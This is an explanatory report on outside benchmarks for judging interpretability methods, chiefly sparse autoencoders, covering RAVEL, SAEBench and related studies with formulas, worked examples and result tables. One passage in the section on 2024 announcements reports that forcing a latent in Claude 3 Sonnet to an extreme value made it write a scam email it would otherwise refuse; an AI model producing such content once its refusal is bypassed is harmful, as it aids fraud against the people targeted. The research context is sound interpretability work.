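# Independently built benchmarks for judging interpretability methods

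## What labs claim and why outsiders want a common test

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. An interpretability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for judging how well an interpretability method works. Since 2024, researchers at universities and small organisations have published several, including RAVEL, SAEBench, AxBench and MIB. These benchmarks run on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect.

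Much of the best-known interpretability work comes from AI companies, and a good deal of it concerns commercial models whose internals only the company can inspect. Outsiders can read the results but cannot rerun the experiments. They can still apply the company's method to a model they do have and see how it scores. How much they can conclude from the score depends on what the method does and on exactly what the company claimed for it.

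### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called an activation. Most current language models are transformers, and researchers often study the activations of a transformer's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel between layers. The stream starts as a vector for the token itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

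Some neurons, the single units of a network, stand for one concept, but most, at least in language models, seem not to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model at Anthropic that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so knowing that this neuron is active tells a researcher almost nothing.

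A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations and uses more directions than the space has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows superposition in a tiny network that had to store five features, meaning concepts that the model itself represents, in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

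Because the directions overlap, one feature's presence makes its neighbours seem faintly present too, an effect called interference. This can be tolerable if features are rare, since rare features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. One half, the encoder, turns an activation *x* into a longer list of numbers *h*. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild *x* from *h*. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out:

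h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The matrices W and the vectors b are what the SAE learns. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of *h* is a latent, which is on for a given token if its value is above zero and off otherwise. Each column of W_D is the direction that belongs to one latent, scaled to length one. So the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, plus a constant. Training adjusts the SAE to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

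L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Researchers report the average number of nonzero latents per token as L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. Later SAE designs enforce sparsity in other ways, but they also trade reconstruction accuracy against sparsity.

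For example, suppose an SAE receives the activation x = (3, 4) and has three latents whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The constants b are zero, and the rows of the encoder are (1, −1), (−1.5, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each row by x gives −1, −0.5 and 5. ReLU turns the first two into zeros, so h = (0, 0, 5) and only the third latent is on. The decoder multiplies that latent's direction, (0.6, 0.8), by 5 and returns (3, 4), which matches x exactly. The reconstruction error is therefore 0, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

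Turning on the first latent at 3 and the second at 4 also gives a perfect copy, but the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 instead of 0.5, so training favours the description with one latent. Training will accept a small error in return for a smaller penalty. If the third latent is at 4.95 instead of 5, the error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.495, for a total of 0.4975. This bias towards values that are too small is called shrinkage, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) write in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they believe it significantly harms SAEs.

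The example also points to a deeper problem. Suppose the model represents two separate concepts, one along each axis, and both are present. The description with two latents is then the true one, but training has discarded it to lower the loss by 0.2, and the loss would not reveal the mistake.

### The missing answer key

In most of machine learning, researchers can easily tell whether a method works by measuring its error on held-out data. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for an equivalent measure for SAEs and found nothing satisfactory, because checking an SAE's dictionary would require a list of the features that the language model actually uses. Nobody has such a list or knows how long it would be. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the number of features in the model they studied, and thought it quite likely that they had found too few by orders of magnitude.

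Developers report proxy metrics, scores that stand in for a quality they cannot measure directly. The usual one is how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations at a given level of sparsity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out a limit of this metric in a footnote to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. An infinitely wide autoencoder could assign one latent to every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction with only one latent active at a time but explain nothing.

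Reconstruction scores also depend heavily on the comparison used. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced real activations in GPT-4 with their largest SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Compared with wiping out the activations altogether, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But wiping out the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. The researchers preferred to compare the result with models trained using less computing power. By that measure, GPT-4 with the same SAE in place predicted text as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

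Scores for explanations of a latent's meaning can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method gave high marks to an explanation that covers every use of "stop", because the many false positives barely lowered the score.

In their September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues still describe the features of trained networks as usually unknown and their evaluation as mostly indirect. They also cite a result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score on these evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything.

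### Three announcements from 2024

Meanwhile, labs made large claims. The three labs in the examples here have since moved on to newer models, but SAEBench scores SAE designs from all three.

In May 2024 Anthropic reported that it had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model. The largest had about 34 million latents. Templeton and colleagues described latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, for errors in code, and for deception and power-seeking. They also changed the model's behaviour by forcing latents to unusual values. When they set a latent for scam emails to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write.

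Anthropic's headline figure of "34 million features" is the size of the SAE's dictionary. It is easy to misread as a count of concepts found in the model because Anthropic called the SAE's units "features". Using the separate word "latent" for the units helps prevent this confusion. About 65% of them did not fire once over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves some 12 million in use. Outsiders could not inspect the model. Anthropic described it as proprietary, did not report its size, and left units of measurement off some of the plots.

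OpenAI followed in June 2024 with *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*, which reported 16 million "oft-interpretable patterns" in GPT-4. The team acknowledged that many of the latents fired with no clear pattern and that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. It thought a full map of a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. GPT-4 was also closed, but OpenAI released its code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small (a much older and smaller open model), and a website for viewing the texts on which the GPT-4 latents fired. Outsiders could therefore browse the GPT-4 latents but not experiment with them.

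Google DeepMind's release that summer differed in that outsiders could open both the model and the SAEs. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) published more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models, covering every layer of the two smaller models and a few layers of the largest. Outsiders could hardly have paid to train these SAEs themselves, since the project used over a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues made modest claims, writing that there was no consensus on what makes a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) has since extended the work to the whole of the lab's next model family.

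### Claims about a method and claims about a model

Anthropic's paper opens with a list of key results that includes both a general claim, that SAEs produce interpretable features for large models, and a more specific finding, that the researchers observed features related to deception, sycophancy, bias and dangerous content.

The statement that SAEs produce interpretable features for large models is a claim about a method, so anyone can test it on any suitable model, including Gemma 2. Poor results there would weaken the claim, although its defenders might reply that the technique works well only on larger models. The statement about deception and sycophancy is a claim about what a technique found inside one particular model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and no experiment on Gemma 2 can confirm or refute it. The method's record on other models can only make that finding more or less believable.

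Templeton and colleagues compared SAE latents with a technique that needs less compute. They averaged the model's activations on a few examples of text with a concept, subtracted the average on a few examples without it, and used the difference as a direction. In most of their case studies, steering the model along that direction failed to change its behaviour as expected, even where steering with a latent had worked. This evidence about the two methods comes from one closed model. The researchers said that they had not rigorously compared their latents with other ways of steering a model, and that it remained to be seen whether the advantage was compelling in practice. Outsiders could investigate this by running a fair test on an open model.

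Claims also differ in strength. Shi and colleagues grade them on a scale that runs from the presence of a feature in the activations to an explanation of how the network computes its output. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations, supports only a claim near the bottom, because it shows that the information is present but the model may not use it. A claim near the top requires an intervention, in which researchers change the internal value while the model runs and measure how its behaviour changes.

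### What makes a benchmark independent

In this report, a benchmark is independently built if most of the people who chose its tasks and scoring rule do not work for the lab whose methods it scores, and if anyone can rerun it with public code on open-weight models.

This definition rules out most of what labs report about their own work. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude 3 Opus, grade from 0 to 3 how well texts matched the proposed meaning of a latent. OpenAI assembled 61 classification tasks to check whether its SAEs had recovered concepts that a good SAE should contain. These are sensible tests, but in each case the developer of the method also designed the test. The definition doesn't require complete separation from the labs, because few benchmarks would then qualify. SAEBench comes mainly from independent researchers and people at small organisations, but one co-author works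 at Anthropic and two also co-wrote the Gemma Scope paper.

Researchers who want a common test disagree about what it should look like. One view is that a method should be judged by its causal effects. RAVEL, for example, tests whether an intervention can make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that any single measure is enough, and SAEBench uses eight. AxBench and MIB compare elaborate methods with simpler ones, on the principle that a new technique should outperform the simpler alternative. Others prefer tests where the right answer is known in advance. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from features that they specified themselves. Some critics hold that none of these tests can settle a claim about a closed model, and that outsiders need access to the model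 itself to check such a claim.

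## Judging a method by its causal effects: RAVEL

Anthropic's scam-email experiment showed that forcing one latent to a high value could change what Claude 3 Sonnet wrote, but it did not show what else the latent changed. A latent that made the model more compliant in general might have led to the same email. By a stricter standard, researchers have found where a model represents a concept only if changing that part of the model changes the concept and nothing else.

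Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models), a benchmark based on this view. They require an interpretability method to describe the model faithfully, identify causes of the model's behaviour, generalise to new inputs, and isolate one concept at a time. RAVEL focuses on isolation, which nobody had used to compare the leading methods.

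### Facts as test cases

RAVEL mostly uses plain facts as its concepts because their right answers are easy to look up. The dataset has five types of entity, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type. For example, Paris has the value "Europe" for the attribute "continent".

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, timezone, latitude, longitude | 3,552 | 150 |
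| Nobel laureate | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | duty, industry, work location, gender bias | 799 | 50 |

Some of these attributes are more closely related than others. A city's country determines its continent, but not the other way round. Its timezone is a good clue to its country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are much less closely related, but the answers to both are numbers from a similar range.

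An attribute prompt, such as "Paris is in the continent of", leads the model to state one attribute of an entity. Some attribute prompts are ordinary sentences and others imitate a database entry. An entity prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", mentions an entity without leading the model to state any of its attributes. Huang and colleagues took the entity prompts from Wikipedia.

A method could do well by memorising its training examples, so RAVEL splits the data in two ways. The entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing, with the same prompt templates throughout. The context split divides the templates in those proportions instead and keeps the entities the same.

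Searching for where a model stores a fact makes little sense if the model never learned it. For their main experiments on Llama2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, Huang and colleagues therefore kept only 2,800 entities and the templates on which the model did best. The model answers 94% to 97% of the prompts in this filtered set correctly, depending on the entity type.

### The interchange intervention

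Suppose a method identifies part of the activation as encoding a city's continent. To test this, researchers run the model on a source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", and record the activation at the last token of the city's name. They then run the model on a base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the supposed continent part of Paris's activation with Tokyo's at the same layer. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. If the method is right, the model should answer "Asia".

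For methods that pick out directions, the swap is a short calculation. Let the rows of a matrix W be the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The new activation is

h_new = h_base + Wᵀ(W h_source − W h_base)

For example, take activations with two entries, (3, 4) for Paris and (10, 5) for Tokyo, and a single direction, (0.6, 0.8). Paris's activation has a component of 5 along that direction, and Tokyo's has a component of 10. The intervention adds the difference of 5 along the direction to Paris's activation, which gives (6, 8). The result has Tokyo's component along the direction but keeps Paris's component at right angles to it. Swapping the whole activation would give (10, 5).

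An interchange intervention only copies values that the model produces for real text. The scam-email experiment pushed a latent far beyond its normal range, so the resulting behaviour may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

RAVEL has one score for changing the target attribute and another for leaving the rest alone. Write II(x, x′) for the model's answer to base prompt x after a swap from source prompt x′. Let E be the base entity, E′ the source entity and A the target attribute. Then

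Cause(A) = share of tests in which II(x, x′) = A's value for E′

Iso(A) = average, over every other attribute B, of the share of tests in which II(x_B, x′) = B's value for E

Disentangle(A) = ½ × [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

Here x_B is a base prompt about attribute B. Huang and colleagues average Disentangle over each entity type's attributes, then over the five types.

Suppose the target attribute is continent, the only other attribute is language, the base is Paris and the source is Tokyo. The Cause test uses the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", and the model passes if it outputs "Asia". The Iso test makes the same swap with the prompt "People in Paris speak", and the model passes if it still outputs "French". A swap that changes only the continent passes both tests and scores 1. A swap that changes both attributes produces "Asia" and "Japanese", which scores 1 on Cause and 0 on Iso, for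 an average of 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if the swap changes nothing, because the model still outputs "Europe" and "French", failing Cause and passing Iso.

By this reasoning, replacing the whole activation should score about 50%, but Huang and colleagues measured 40.5% on the entity split and 39.5% on the context split. The replacement probably often disrupts the old answer without producing the new one, and so fails both the Cause and Iso tests. This can happen because it changes only one token at one layer, while a model can spread an attribute over several. Results for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, suggest how the two scores might divide. PCA usually did best when it swapped as many directions as possible, which is close to replacing the whole activation. On verbs it had not seen in training, it scored 78.6% on Cause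 and 4.0% on Iso, for an average of 41.3%.

The better baseline is an intervention with no effect. Since Llama2-7B answers about 95% of the filtered prompts correctly, such an intervention would score about 95% on Iso and close to zero on Cause, or roughly 48% overall. It would score somewhat higher if many pairs of entities shared a value. The main results table in *RAVEL* omits this baseline, and several of the methods look weaker when compared with it.

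### How DAS and MDAS learn, and how they scored

The two strongest methods learn from interventions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from random directions. For each training pair it performs the swap, compares the model's answer with the source entity's value, and adjusts the directions to make that value more likely. The language model itself stays fixed. In symbols, DAS minimises

L_Cause = CE(II(x, x′), A's value for E′)

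where CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. Nothing in this loss discourages directions that drag other attributes along. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, or MDAS, which adds a second term:

L = L_Cause + average over every other attribute B of CE(II(x_B, x′), B's value for E)

The second term is small when the answers about other attributes stay as they were.

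| Method | What it learns from | Entity split (%) | Context split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | activations | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | activations | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | interventions on the target | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | interventions on the target | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | interventions on all attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
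| MDAS | interventions on all attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The neuron mask selects individual entries of the activation vector rather than directions. MDAS beat the mask by 7.9 and 15.8 points, and the mask's multi-task version by 6.4 and 11.7. This supports the idea that models store concepts along directions that span multiple neurons.

MDAS improves on DAS by isolating the target attribute better, though its Cause score is lower. On new cities, DAS changed the target attribute 73.0% of the time and left the others intact 51.3% of the time. MDAS changed the target 57.1% of the time and left the others intact 89.8% of the time.

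The adversarial probe's results support the warning that a probe may read information the model does not use. Linear probes read almost every attribute in RAVEL with perfect accuracy when the entities were familiar, but swapping the directions that the adversarial probe used scored only 50.9%.

The SAE scored about the same as an intervention with no effect would have, but the reason differed by attribute. On new cities, swapping its latents for language did very little, changing the language 5.0% of the time with an Iso score of 91.8%. Swapping its latents for country changed the country 70.0% of the time, but Iso fell to 40.4% because other attributes often changed too.

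MDAS also has cases of the first kind. On new verbs, its Cause score was 8.8% and its Iso score was 90.2%, which average to a Disentangle score of 49.5%. MDAS never had to produce the past tenses of these verbs in training, which may be why it did much better on verbs in the context split. An overall Disentangle score can therefore hide a nearly total failure to change anything, so it is worth reading Cause and Iso separately.

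### Attributes that would not come apart

Some pairs of attributes were hard for every method to separate, including all five that learned from labels or interventions. Country and language were one such pair, and latitude and longitude were another, though language and continent could be separated fairly well.

A low score on a pair means either that the method missed a separation that exists in the model or that the model does not keep the two attributes apart. Agreement among five methods with different training objectives makes the second more likely, and Huang and colleagues treat such failures as findings about the model's knowledge. How well a method separates attributes also depends on the layer. In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, MDAS separated country from a city's other attributes best at layer 16. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used MDAS to isolate language in the newer Llama-3.1-8B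 and found that layer 14 worked best.

RAVEL's scoring is also awkward, because a model that really came to place Paris in Japan should place Paris in Asia too. RAVEL counts that answer as a failure of isolation. A perfect score on cities therefore requires the model to give contradictory answers, and a method that found the representation from which the model works out everything else about a city would score lower. The objection is weaker for country and language, since a city can become part of another country without changing its language.

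### Was the comparison fair to SAEs?

Training MDAS minimises a loss that is very nearly the benchmark's own score, whereas training an SAE uses no attribute labels or interventions. Huang and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier for each attribute and kept the SAE latents to which it gave large weights. This selects latents that predict the attribute, which may not be the ones that affect the model's answer. They comment that more supervision unsurprisingly led to better results.

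The test also put the SAE at a disadvantage, because inserting its inexact copy of an activation can damage the model's answers before anyone swaps a latent. The other methods in the comparison can convert an activation into their own terms and back without loss. Huang and colleagues call this an important caveat, and say that the larger the reconstruction error, the less faithful the method is to the model. Whether that makes the test unfair depends on its purpose. The damage gets in the way of measuring how well SAE latents line up with concepts, but it should count as a defect if the SAE is meant to describe the model.

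RAVEL trained its own small SAE, with 16,384 latents, on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type. The result is therefore weak evidence about the much larger SAEs that labs have trained on far more text.

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) removed part of the imbalance. Geiger also co-wrote *RAVEL*. Chaudhary and Geiger took four SAEs that others had trained and released: one from OpenAI, two from Apollo Research and one from Joseph Bloom. For each SAE, they used interventions to train a mask that selects which latents to swap. They trained the same kind of mask on neurons as a baseline. They used DAS as a ceiling, reasoning that if DAS can find directions that separate two attributes, an SAE's latents could in principle cover those directions too.

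The test was narrow. GPT-2 small gets few facts right, so Chaudhary and Geiger gave it five worked examples in each prompt and used only country and continent. After they removed cities on which the model failed and cities with names longer than one token, 40 cities were left. Pairing these gave 3,200 interventions. The table shows Disentangle scores at layer 1, where all four SAEs were available.

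| What the mask selects from | Change country, keep continent (%) | Change continent, keep country (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 |
| Apollo SAEs | 54 and 59 | 52 and 57 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 |

OpenAI's SAE roughly matched the neurons, and the other three scored lower. At layer 5, OpenAI's SAE scored 70% both ways, slightly below the neurons. An SAE is supposed to divide up a model better than neurons do, so a tie is a poor result, even though latents were now selected using the same information as neurons.

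The neuron baseline is less impressive than its 71% score suggests. To change the country, the mask swapped 89% of the neurons. The country then changed 96% of the time, but the continent was right only 46% of the time. To change the continent, the mask swapped 12% of the neurons, and the country was right 97% of the time and the continent 48%. Swapping nearly all the neurons in the first case and almost none in the second would produce similar results if about half of the city pairs shared a continent. So OpenAI's SAE may have matched a baseline that barely separated country from continent.

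Reconstruction error explains part of the poor results. With Bloom's SAE in place at layer 1 and no swap, GPT-2 small gave the right country only 56% of the time. OpenAI's SAE preserved 95% of the answers, which fits its better score. Under one of the Apollo SAEs, the model kept only 1% of its knowledge of countries, yet swapping that SAE's latents apparently produced the right new country 86% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

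This is a small example of outsiders checking a lab's method. For the two facts they tested, the latents of OpenAI's SAE did not divide the model's knowledge cleanly. This weakens the general claim that SAEs split a model into separate concepts, but not OpenAI's specific findings about GPT-4.

Masks have since become the usual way to run this test on SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, train one over SAE latents in SAEBench's version of RAVEL. The comparison with DAS is still uneven, because RAVEL doesn't test whether a method can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Much of the appeal of SAEs is that they might do this, whereas DAS and MDAS need someone to name the concept and supply labelled examples.

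### HyperDAS and the risk of inserting the answer

If training on interventions raises the score, a more flexible method trained on them should raise it further. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama3-8B in *HyperDAS*. With MDAS, researchers choose by hand which token to intervene on, and the method learns only the directions. HyperDAS adds a second network that reads a description such as "the country of a city" along with the model's activations on both prompts. This network chooses which tokens to copy from, which to overwrite and which directions to swap. With a separate network for each entity type, HyperDAS scored 84.7%, against 76.0% for MDAS, but took about 2.4 times as much computing power to train.

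Sun and colleagues worried that such a powerful method might insert new information into the model instead of finding what is there. For example, the second network could do well on both Cause and Iso without locating the concept, by intervening only when the base prompt was about the target attribute. To prevent this, they hid the part of the base prompt that reveals the attribute. They also penalised the network for blending many tokens together, and at test time forced it to pair each source token with at most one base token. On occupations, a version trained without the penalty scored about 94% when it could blend tokens but did badly under the strict pairing.

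If a model keeps a concept in a particular place, a method should both read and overwrite it there. But in another experiment by Sun and colleagues, using city names of three tokens, the 84.7% version read the attribute from the last token in at least 95% of cases, but wrote it to the second-to-last. When they trained a version that had to treat the two prompts alike, the score fell to 76.9%, less than a point above MDAS. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from finding effective places to edit the model, which is a weaker achievement than finding where the model keeps the concept.

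The same problem came up in a competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpretability. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two extensions of DAS, both submitted by one team. Both passed activations through a non-linear function during training, and both beat plain DAS on RAVEL's city attributes by 8 to 12 points. Arad and colleagues, who organised the competition, welcomed the gains but warned that non-linear methods are flexible enough to find almost any concept, including ones the model does not have, and called for further controls to rule this out.

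A high RAVEL score is good evidence that an intervention controls the model's answers, but weaker evidence that the method describes how the model normally produces those answers. This second kind of evidence gets weaker as the method has more freedom.

### Random directions as a baseline

The competition used the version of RAVEL in *MIB* (2025), which covers only a city's continent, country and language. Half of its test prompts are about the target attribute and half are about the others, so an intervention that changes nothing again gets about half of the answers right. Muratore and Mathis measured this baseline in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) by swapping as many randomly chosen directions as DAS uses. The table combines their random baseline with other scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers.

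| What the intervention swaps | Continent (%) | Country (%) | Language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Random directions | 62 | 51 | 56 |
| SAE latents chosen by a mask | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| DAS directions | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | 84 | 70 | 72 |

The SAE scores within two points of random directions on every attribute, and within three on Gemma 2's two-billion-parameter model. DAS does clearly better than random directions, but by only seven points on country and language. Muratore and Mathis's method, which learns from the model's existing answers and needs no correct labels, scores lower than DAS on all three attributes in both models.

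In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs on Gemma 2 in the normal way and others with directions that had to stay fixed at random values or close to them. On SAEBench's version of RAVEL, one common design scored between 0.72 and 0.74 with normal training at the less sparse settings, and as high as 0.78 when its directions had to stay close to their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that success at causal editing cannot by itself distinguish what an SAE has learned from a good spread of random directions.

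Their numbers support a narrower conclusion. SAEs with completely fixed random directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62, well below normally trained SAEs. The SAEs that scored about as well as normally trained ones could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. RAVEL scores do seem to depend on whether an SAE's directions have adapted to the model at all, but training beyond that point may make little difference. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.657 and one trained on 500 million scored 0.641. That gap is not much larger than the spread of about 0.01 between training runs that *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports for a different SAE.

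## Judging a method by many measures at once: SAEBench

A RAVEL score measures how well a method can change one fact without disturbing others. Readers can learn almost nothing from it about whether people can understand an SAE's latents, or how much of the model's activity the SAE misses. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because they think no single measure captures an SAE's quality, so the fairest check is a standard set of different measures. RAVEL is one of its eight metrics. SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, whereas RAVEL can also compare them with probes or DAS.

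### The case against a single number

Researchers who propose a new kind of SAE have mostly judged it by how accurately it reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues object that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly but explain nothing, an extreme case that OpenAI's researchers had already mentioned. Such an SAE would be like a phrasebook with a separate entry for every possible sentence, which could translate anything without showing what any word means.

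Reconstruction can mislead in less extreme cases too, and Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give a short mathematical reason. Take a simplified autoencoder with no ReLU and no sparsity penalty, and suppose that the model represents some concept along the direction (1, 0). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) captures the concept in one latent. A dictionary with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) reconstructs every activation just as well, but the concept now appears as 0.6 in one latent and −0.8 in the other. In general, if the columns of W are the directions, the matrix WWᵀ turns an activation into its copy. For any rotation Q,

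(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

so rotating the dictionary leaves the copy unchanged.

The sparsity penalty in a real SAE rules out many such rotations, but Gupte and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. They repeatedly trained Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model, on text that its previous version had generated. After each round they adjusted an existing SAE to the changed model, and its reconstruction largely recovered. Probes that read all the latents also recovered, but probes that read only the few best latents stayed worse than in a control model trained on real text, so the information was still there but spread across more latents. In Gemma-2-2B the results varied with the layer and the metric.

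Karvonen and colleagues also argue against averaging several metrics into one score. Users need different things from an SAE, such as latents they can understand when reading them by hand, or accurate reconstruction when running a model with the SAE in place. The metrics also differ in scale and noise, so any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. For example, if SAEs score between 0.70 and 0.75 on one metric and between 0.1 and 0.4 on another, a plain average would rank them almost entirely by the second.

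Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, accept the use of several metrics but say that nobody has specified what goal the metrics jointly serve, which makes it hard to justify these eight over any others. They compare new metrics to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers added to rescue the earth-centred model of the heavens. They propose that the goal should be for latents to match concepts one to one, with few latents active at a time, and derive five criteria from it, such as that no two latents should duplicate each other.

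The complaint seems right, but Zhang and Wang's remedy also relies on proxy metrics because there is no answer key. A stated goal would mainly help in deciding which metrics deserve the most weight.

### The eight metrics

The table gives each metric's running time for one SAE with about 16,000 latents on a single consumer graphics card. Preparing the tests takes another two and a half hours but only has to be done once, so an outsider can score an SAE on all eight metrics in an afternoon.

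| Metric | A high score means that | Minutes per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | the model still predicts text well with the SAE's copies in place | 9 |
| Automated interpretation | a language model can describe when a latent fires | 9 |
| Sparse probing | one or a few latents are enough to recognise a concept | 3 |
| Feature absorption | a general latent fires wherever its concept is present | 26 |
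| RAVEL | swapping latents changes one fact and leaves others alone | 45 |
| Unlearning | suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject only | 10 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | deleting a few latents rids a classifier of an unwanted cue | 6 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | deleting one concept's latents leaves other concepts alone | 2 |

### Reconstruction and readability

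Loss recovered compares three measurements of how badly the model predicts the next token:

Loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal cross-entropy, H* is its cross-entropy when the SAE's copies replace the activations, and H₀ is its cross-entropy when zeros replace them. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 10.5, the score is (2.7 − 10.5) / (2.5 − 10.5) = 0.975. OpenAI's researchers pointed out that the comparison with zeros makes poor copies look better than they are.

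For automated interpretation, SAEBench has GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read passages on which a latent fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and write a description of the latent. The model then uses this description to predict which of 14 new passages make the latent fire. The latent fires on four of them, and the other ten are chosen at random. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents.

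A judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time for a latent that rarely fires, so a score of 0.75 is only slightly better than that baseline. The score can also penalize overly broad descriptions too little, as in OpenAI's "don't stop" example.

The average also gives every latent the same weight. Zhang and Wang studied dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents and found that the ten latents that fired most often typically made up 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The latents that contributed most were harder to interpret. An SAE can therefore get a good average even if the latents that contribute most to its description of the model are hard to interpret.

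### Looking for a concept in one latent

Sparse probing tests whether an SAE has a latent for a concept that people chose in advance. If the concept is French text, the test averages each latent over the tokens of a passage and picks the latent whose averages differ most between French passages and others. It then trains a simple classifier on that latent alone and tests it on new passages. SAEBench has 35 such yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. The main results use one latent, but SAEBench also has versions that use two and five, for concepts that an SAE splits across several latents.

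Every SAE in the study scored much higher than a single entry of the residual stream, which scored 0.65 on the same test in Gemma-2-2B. But the SAEs' scores were so close together that they barely distinguished one design from another. Korznikov and colleagues later found that SAEs with parts frozen at or near random values came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones on the five-latent version of the test. A decent probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own directions.

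### Feature absorption

The pressure for sparsity encourages a fault called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the "short" latent's direction can include the "starts with S" direction, and the general latent can stay off for that word. One latent then represents both features, just as training led to one latent at 5 rather than two at 3 and 4 in the earlier example.

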